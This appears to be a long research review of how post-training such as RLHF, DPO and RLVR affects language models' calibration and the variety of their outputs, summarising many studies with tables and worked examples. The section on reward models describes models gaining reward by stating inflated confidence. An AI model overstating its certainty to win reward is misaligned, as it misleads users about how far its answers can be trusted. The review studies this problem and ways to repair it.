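Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer by the probability of the answer's tokens, the share of repeated samples that give that answer, or the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

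Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. With longer answers, the probability is spread over many wordings, so researchers draw repeated samples and count how often each meaning occurs. A model can also state its confidence in words, but that statement is generated text and need not match the token probabilities or the sample counts. A model might answer "Canberra" in all 50 samples and still write that it is 80% sure. Training can change one of these measures without changing another, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

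### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured the probability that Anthropic's models assigned to each option's letter in multiple-choice questions. The largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

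"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a brief side experiment on an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's calibration looked very poor, but adjusting its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 removed most of the error on three different sets of questions.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the problem widely known with two calibration plots. The points lay close to the diagonal for the pretrained model but not for the post-trained model.

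### What a temperature can repair

A single temperature can undo training that has sharpened every distribution by the same amount. Suppose a calibrated base model gives four options the probabilities in the top row below, and training raises each to the power 2.5 and rescales them. A temperature of 2.5 takes the corresponding root and restores the original numbers exactly. The last two rows show a model that has also swapped options A and B:

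| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Sharpened | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Sharpened, at temperature 2.5 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Sharpened and reordered | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Sharpened and reordered, at temperature 2.5 | 25% | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Temperature never changes the ranking, so the reordered model still ranks B first at every setting. At a temperature of 2.5, it gives B a 60% probability, although B is right only 25% of the time. A very high temperature would lower that probability to 25%, matching B's accuracy, but would also give all four options the same probability.

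A single temperature also can't correct the model's confidence if training sharpens its probabilities more on some subjects than on others. If training left the probabilities on history questions unchanged but raised those on chemistry questions to the fourth power, a temperature of 2.5 would make the model underconfident about history and leave it overconfident about chemistry.

The success of a single temperature therefore suggests that Anthropic's training had mostly exaggerated the model's existing preferences between options. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot fix. The adjustment is also useful only for reading probabilities, because generating long text at such a high temperature would produce many improbable tokens, as Janus found with text-davinci-002.

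### Asking the model how sure it is

Several commercial chatbots do not reveal their token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore estimated a model's probabilities from ten samples per question and compared them with the confidence that the model stated in its reply. They used trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. These are some of the calibration errors:

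| Model | Trivia: samples | Trivia: stated | Science: samples | Science: stated | Science: stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. Its calibration improved greatly on the science questions when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Similarly, people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason before answering did not help.

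One plausible explanation is that a model predicts its confidence separately from its answer. Training can make a model repeat one answer in every sample without removing what it has learned about which questions are hard. However, even when GPT-4 gave four guesses, its stated confidences had a calibration error of 0.198 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.445 for confidences estimated from its samples.

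The TruthfulQA result may be due more to the questions than to RLHF, since people chose questions that web text often answers incorrectly. The argument that pretraining produces calibration applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA when the prompt included the answer options, so the question format probably contributes too.

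### Reward models prefer confident answers

Human feedback can also distort the confidence a model states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers and added a random confidence score to each. Given two copies of the same answer with different scores, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. A model trained to maximise such a reward can therefore increase it by stating high confidence.

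They tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence. Claiming 90% confidence brings a bonus of 0.8 if the answer scores 1 point above average, and a penalty of 0.8 if it scores 1 point below. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct, because each uses human preference or reward as a stand-in for correctness.

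For Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the results without step-by-step reasoning were:

| Training | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.589 |
| PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.582 |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.557 |
| PPO with adjusted rewards | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.584 |

The repairs reduced the calibration error with little loss in the models' scores on two tests of chat ability. But on this test they mainly lowered the models' confidence and did not make it a better guide to which answers were right, since the AUROC stayed about the same or fell.

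Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as raising expected calibration error (ECE), but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Greater accuracy explains at least part of this drop. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, PPO with step-by-step reasoning cut ECE from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equaled its accuracy plus its ECE, and so was above 98% both before and after PPO. For Mistral 7B, PPO raised the error in some comparisons and lowered it in others, mostly by small amounts.

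### Calibration over meanings

The strongest evidence that base models are calibrated on open-ended questions comes from Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group had the right answer. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and two levels of mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

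Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate models had no advantage. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

The explanation builds on the earlier argument that pretraining should already have removed any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no systematic adjustment of its confidence would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes every loss-reducing adjustment that is easy to learn.

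An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answers. To make the answer "Paris" less likely overall, the model must shift probability at the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It therefore has to represent how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it has written anything. It does not need to represent whether that answer is correct.

If this account is right, calibration should fail when a model must reason its way to an answer. Base models were indeed underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. If 60% of the samples reach the right answer and the rest give different wrong answers, the most common answer is right nearly every time, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

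Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. For each model, they trained a small add-on to immediately predict the distribution of final answers the model would produce. The well-calibrated models were the ones whose answer distributions the add-on could learn to predict.

The first step of the argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy loss. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it does not rule it out.

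Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of each training stage: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence that preference training can damage calibration after SFT has left it largely intact, but only indirect evidence about RLHF with a reward model.

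### Does imitation already do the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) got a contrasting result in an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and measured its calibration on next tokens, the first tokens of names in Wikipedia text, and multiple-choice questions. Training on example answers generally made calibration worse, and the harm grew with repeated passes through the data. PPO then caused no significant further harm, even after three passes.

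How much SFT damaged calibration depended on the training examples. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that a GPT model generated from 175 starting tasks, did the most harm. OpenAssistant, for which thousands of volunteers wrote conversations, did less, and one pass of training on it improved calibration on the multiple-choice questions. The Alpaca answers were also more alike in meaning, like the narrow examples that may have removed much of the variety from the output of Olmo's Think models.

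SFT can harm calibration even though it minimises cross-entropy loss, because it minimises that loss on a small set of examples rather than on new text. With repeated passes, a model can become more certain of the examples while its predictions elsewhere get worse. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same reason for the overconfidence of many image classifiers, whose developers often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. The 16 passes that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's SFT model are a similar case.

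Several features of the experiment may explain why PPO looked harmless. PPO started from the Alpaca model after three passes, when it was already poorly calibrated. Zhu and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of additional ones, and they had found that LoRA limits the harm from SFT. Finally, GPT-4 rather than humans ranked the answers for the reward model.

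The two studies are therefore compatible. SFT can preserve or damage calibration, depending on the training examples and the number of passes over them. Preference training can then damage any calibration that remains.

### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

Rewarding only correctness can cause overconfidence, even though a program that checks answers doesn't reward a confident tone. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied much less from answer to answer.

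Greater accuracy can hide overconfidence in the ECE, so the researchers also used a version that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in an answer, but an average confidence of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with that definition, because a 1,000-token solution would need an average probability of about 0.9999 per token to reach it. The reported values are probably per-token averages or cover only part of the answer, so the upward trend is more meaningful than the exact levels.

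Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward reduces overconfidence, but two earlier methods that do this produced less accurate models than ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, an update that favours right answers also raises its average confidence. An update that improves calibration has to lower that average, so the two updates partly cancel.

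One method has the model write a confidence score after its answer and trains the two parts separately. It rewards the answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for matching both the correctness of that answer and the success rate of the whole group of samples. If three of eight samples are correct, the group's success rate is about 38%, which is a steadier target than a single right or wrong result.

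Across five mathematics tests, this method cut the ECE from 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. It improves the model's predictions of its own success but does nothing to make its solutions more varied, so a model's stated uncertainty could be reliable even if it writes the same solution every time.

### Retraining on questions with known answers

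Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to preference collapse, which they think carries over from choices between answers to choices between the letters A, B, C and D. Their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, takes a finished model and trains it with cross-entropy loss on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. These are the calibration errors for three DPO models, on new questions from the same collections and on a separate science test:

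| Model | Same collections: DPO | With temperature | After fine-tuning | Science test: DPO | With temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning beat the best temperature in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. It also raised accuracy by about 2 to 4.5 percentage points across the two tests and left the models' scores in chat comparisons roughly unchanged. Adjusting the temperature alone left substantial errors, which suggests that DPO had done more to these models than sharpen their probabilities uniformly.

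A stronger version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy on the original collections from about 62% to 83% or more, but on the science test it did no better than the milder version. Most of the extra gain was therefore specific to those collections. When the researchers minimised calibration error alone, the model guessed at random, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

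The researchers deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, so the original errors in the table are not typical of all assistants. They left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was already fairly well calibrated. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the repair works for free-form answers.

### Predicting what other people write

A model can be calibrated about facts and still be poor at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models have higher perplexity than their base models on articles and conversations, meaning they predict this text less well. Taken alone, this could be another effect of sharpening, since an overconfident model gives too little probability to unexpected words, and its perplexity rises steeply when a writer uses one. If so, raising the temperature might fix this too.

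To test this, Li and colleagues used a guessing game that depends only on the ranking of words. The model reads a story passage without its last word and ranks the possible continuations, and the score is the number of wrong guesses it ranks above the right one. These are the results for Llama 2 and Meta's chat version of it:

| Model | Right on the first guess | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
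| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The chat models ranked the right word lower on average, so their training had changed the order of the candidates, which adjusting the temperature cannot undo. At 70 billion parameters, the model's first guess was right almost as often as before, and the ranking worsened mostly further down the list. Meta trained the chat models with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison does not show which caused the change.

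The chat models' extreme certainty appears mainly when they continue their own writing. On text written by people, their distributions were no narrower than the base models', with slightly more tokens above a probability of one in 100 million. On the chat models' own text, far fewer tokens were above that threshold.

### Repeated phrases and long answers

Li and colleagues suggest that this certainty helps a model write long answers. They took 80 questions, such as how Python and JavaScript differ, and sampled 100 answers to each. To make the comparison fair, they restricted the base model's sampling more tightly, so that its answers contained roughly the same share of distinct short word sequences as the RLHF model's.

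Even so, the RLHF model's answers shared much more long text than the base model's did. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of the RLHF model's answers to a question, and the most common sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence, appeared in about a quarter. The researchers lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. Many of the RLHF model's answers contained the same long phrases in the same order, with more varied text in between, a structure that the base model's answers lacked.

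Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and propose that they act as an implicit outline. A base model picks each token from a wide range of possibilities, and one bad choice can send the rest of the text off course. If each token had a 1% chance of being such a choice, only about 5% of 300-token answers would avoid one. A model that reliably returns to familiar phrases has fewer possible continuations to plan for. They argue that anything pursuing a distant goal needs its own later steps to be predictable, whereas a good predictor of other people's text has to spread its probability over several continuations wherever those people might write different things.

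As further evidence, the researchers trained a simple linear model to predict upcoming tokens from the internal activations of Llama 2 7B. It predicted tokens several steps ahead better for the RLHF model's text than for the base model's. But they acknowledge that more repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model plans.

Reinforcement learning could also produce anchor spans without planning, by strengthening stock phrases that happen to accompany good content. The answers overlapped most at the beginning and the end, where stock openings and conclusions are likely. Supporting the planning account would require suppressing the shared phrases and checking whether the answers become less coherent, which Li and colleagues did not do.

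Li and colleagues also argue that a model of fixed size must trade prediction against action to some extent. That may be true at the limit, but it does not imply that today's losses in prediction are unavoidable. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, which trained the policy to predict web pages throughout, and the chat-template experiments showed that some narrowing depends on the format of the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest a system that uses both models, in which the base model predicts what might happen and the trained model decides what to do.

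## Which uses suffer from the loss of variety?

A narrow output distribution helps when a task calls for one consistent answer, provided that it is narrow around the right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol wants only the right answer. A shop wants its chatbot to tell every customer the same rule about returns, and an accountant who uses a model to sort invoices wants each invoice to land in the same category if the job has to run again. If the shop's chatbot states the returns rule correctly 80% of the time and its errors all differ, two customers get the same answer 64% of the time. If it states the rule correctly 98% of the time, they get the same answer 96% of the time.

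Much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model is reliability of this kind. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the models they started from, using eight answers per problem and a fixed length limit. It split each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right once finished (reliability), and solving problems that the other model got wrong all eight times. Sixteen of the starting models already finished nearly all their answers. On physics problems, training made all sixteen more reliable, which added 3.2 percentage points on average, while finishing added only 0.2 points. Across all 20 models, newly solved problems added 0.3 points. Because these problems have checkable answers, the result is only indirect evidence about customer service.

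Less variety also makes errors harder to notice. If a chatbot states the same wrong returns rule in every conversation, asking again will not expose the mistake, whereas differing answers would have been a warning.

### Searching by repeated sampling

A programmer can have a model write a hundred programs and keep any that passes the tests. This kind of search needs only one success, so its usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

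pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero:

| Model | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@9 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 52% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. In practice p is unknown, and drawing just k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute the chance that a random k of them include a correct one:

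pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers among 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images, though they studied RLVR rather than RLHF. In mathematics, they isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that had gone straight to that stage. The trained models led on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

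They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in accuracy, with little loss in pass@256. After that, accuracy on new problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

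Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. After RLVR, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

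Low entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. A KL penalty also failed to preserve variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiments with summaries.

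### Can RLVR teach a model to solve new problems?

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

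They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6. Correct reasoning scores 0.3 above this average and flawed reasoning 0.3 below it, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends directly only on the answer.

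Guessing probably does not explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

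In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this implies. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, so it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the model's output. In their run of 20 passes through the training problems, the last 15 passes changed the results on two harder tests, raising pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowering pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

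During the same training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost a larger number that the base model could solve, so a falling total can hide real gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Some of these gains may be rare solutions that became common, because 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

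Another reply is that most RLVR runs are too short and too narrow. The ProRL project trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, and its developers argued that this expanded what the model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models against their starting model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the new successes were outside mathematics, and on a few non-mathematical puzzles ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

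Their results also show how much a user with only one attempt gains. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

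Yang's models had already learned to reason at length before their reinforcement learning, and they too learned to solve few new problems. He examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only about five (3.5%) still counted as new gains after he sampled more answers or read the solutions.

The two sides may be describing different conditions. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that the curves must cross if training reduces success on hard problems the base model rarely solves, and need not cross otherwise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the losses on rarely solved problems, like problem B in the example. A training run may never sample the rare correct solution and may meanwhile reinforce other behavior. The base model has little success to lose on problems far beyond its ability, and training continues to reward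 its frequent successes on easy ones.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied even on problems where it earns no reward. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the training questions a model had solved at least once by each point in reinforcement learning, and compared this with the count from an equal number of samples from the unchanged starting model. The model being trained solved questions faster at first, but by the end it had solved fewer than the starting model.

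Song and colleagues found that after training, the model gave fewer different answers even to questions it had never solved. Those questions gave no signal about correctness, since every answer to them was wrong. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so concentrating on one answer to the solved questions also made its answers to the unsolved ones less varied. This makes a later success less likely, because the model keeps giving the same few wrong answers.

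The loss of variety therefore matters mainly for searches that make hundreds of attempts. None of these experiments tests whether a reward model trained on human rankings causes a similar loss.

### Writing with a model

A writer may be pleased with every suggestion a model makes, but the loss of variety appears only when many writers' texts are compared. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. Each writer wrote one essay alone, one with the original GPT-3 and one with text-davinci-003 (called InstructGPT in the paper), and some repeated the set of three on new topics. This gave 100 essays per condition, ten on each topic.

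Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The sampling settings favoured variety. Writers asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted roughly 70% with either model. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in the essays written with it, and InstructGPT 32%.

Padmakumar and He had another language model reduce each essay to its key points, and measured how much wording those points shared with the key points of the other essays on the same topic. They also grouped similar key points and counted the distinct ones, using several thresholds for how similar two points had to be:

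| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other essays on the topic | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points, at one threshold | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to each other than essays written alone, a statistically significant difference. The difference between essays written with GPT-3 and essays written alone was smaller and not significant. The text the writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the increase in similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed.

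The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from 300 essays, because the significance test for similarity treats them as independent. Only 38 people wrote them, and each essay's similarity score depends on the other essays on the same topic. On the other hand, the writers supplied about two-thirds of the text themselves, which limited how similar any model could make the essays. The loss of variety may be greater when people let a model draft the whole text.

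The study compares two finished models that also differ in other training, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF. InstructGPT might also have led to more similar essays simply because its suggestions stayed on topic, and relevant suggestions have more in common than stray ones.

### Standing in for groups of people

Some researchers use language models in place of people for polls, user studies and psychological experiments. This works only if the model reproduces both the average answer and the differences between people. Padmakumar and He cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023) as evidence that language models do not represent the views of all demographic groups equally. Rewarding the majority's preference would make this worse, because optimisation can make a model almost always give an answer that only 60% of people prefer.

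A model can reproduce a poll's percentages without simulating a realistic group of people. Suppose half of all people always associate the word "justice" with blue and the other half always with gold. If one person answers twice, the two answers always match, while answers from two different people match only half the time. A model that picks blue or gold at random for each answer produces the same percentages, but its simulated people have no stable views, so two answers match only half the time even when they come from the same person.

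Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, based a test on this distinction. In one task, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", answering twice for each word. In the other, people had judged which of two things was more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used these similarity judgments to estimate how many different versions of a concept existed in the group. Concepts of common animals should have few versions, and concepts of US politicians should have many.

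The researchers tested ten openly available models on both tasks. They simulated different individuals by raising the temperature or by putting different text before the question, such as a description of a person. In the colour task, no model came close to the variety among people. In the similarity task, only a few models without preference training reached it. Models trained with human or AI feedback were usually at least as uniform as their counterparts without it. The exception was Google's Gemma in the colour task when the researchers raised the temperature.

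Putting unrelated, shuffled text before the question increased variety more than describing a person did. This casts doubt on the use of personas, since the added variety may not reflect how people differ.

Murthy and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of preference training than the essay study does, because they compare variants of the same models. But some of the comparison models were base models while others already had instruction training, and some of the preference training used AI feedback. Models with no preference training also fell short on variety, and that shortfall must have another cause, such as the pretraining text or the use of temperature and prompts to simulate individuals.

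Models have changed since then, but on at least some tasks their answers are still less varied than people's. In Parikh's 2026 census of one-word answers, the models gave far fewer effective answers than students had in older surveys. The census did not try to simulate individuals, so it is evidence of how narrow the models' answers are as a group, but not of whether newer models can represent individual people.

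### The range of information

People who use chatbots instead of search engines may all receive the same few facts about a subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this across 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They made 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped two claims together if each implied the other.

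The score for a topic is the effective number of different claims, calculated from entropy as in the four seasons example. The score depends on how many claims are collected, because a varied source keeps producing new ones long after a repetitive source has run out. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the sets of claims until each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its source would eventually produce. For comparison, they applied the same method to the top 40 Google results for each topic.

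The range of claims widened over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. The largest increases were in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which had more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results, which made search at least 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but the same figures make it about 16% less varied.

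That gap applies to what many people would see collectively. A single user who asks one question or opens one web page sees a tiny part of either range. The gap is also underestimated, because Wright and colleagues could not always collect enough search results to match the models' coverage.

The widening over time depends on how one measures variety. When the researchers compared whole answers by embedding similarity, as the *Artificial Hivemind* study had done, they found little change except for the first Gemma model and GPT-5. They consider this measure too coarse for facts. By this measure, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to the claim that he is not.

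Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 effective claims, small ones about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and therefore repeat standard accounts more closely. Errors could also contribute to the difference, because the method does not check whether claims are true. A small model that invents ten different birthplaces for a politician would get credit for ten claims, so a wider range of claims does not necessarily mean a wider range of knowledge.

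Giving the models search results added about 657 effective claims on average. Wright and colleagues ran the searches from the United States, and the benefit was larger for the United States and several other big countries than for Ethiopia or Saudi Arabia. It also tended to be larger where the search results were more varied. In a separate comparison with Wikipedia, the models' English answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones for five of eight countries. The difference was not significant for the other three.

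The study includes 27 post-trained models and no base models, so it cannot show how much of the narrowness comes from RLHF. A base model might also give a narrow account, because the web contains more text in English than in most other languages and repeats some facts far more often than others. The study also cannot explain the improvement over time, since successive releases differ in their pretraining data, post-training and the detail of their answers.

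Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a similar narrowness in leading models, which repeatedly gave the same few standard answers to questions with many valid ones. An accuracy test would mark each of those answers correct. The standard explanation may serve a single student well, but if everyone in a class asks the same model, they may never see other valid explanations.

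## Can variety be restored without losing quality?

Attempts to restore variety change how a program samples tokens, how someone writes the prompt, or how the model is trained. Changing the sampling settings is easiest, but it can only adjust the probabilities that the model produces after training.

### Raising the temperature

Suppose a collapsed model completes "My favourite season is" with "autumn" 90% of the time, "spring" 7%, "summer" 2% and "winter" just under 1%. The last 0.01% is split equally among 10,000 tokens that make no sense there. The final column below is for a 100-token text, assuming every token has the same risk of making no sense.

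| Temperature | autumn | spring | summer | winter | Senseless tokens | At least one in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 84% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3.7% | 98% |
| 2 | 39% | 11% | 6% | 4% | 41% | nearly 100% |

At temperature 1, "autumn" is 90 million times as probable as any one senseless token. At temperature 2, it is only about 9,500 times as probable, and there are 10,000 senseless tokens. The higher temperature therefore lowers the probability of "autumn" by 51 percentage points, and 41 of those points go to senseless tokens.

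Cutting off improbable tokens helps only partly. Min-p sampling, at a typical setting of 0.1, removes every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. At temperature 1.5, this removes the nonsense tokens but also "summer" and "winter", which brings the probability of "autumn" back to 85%.

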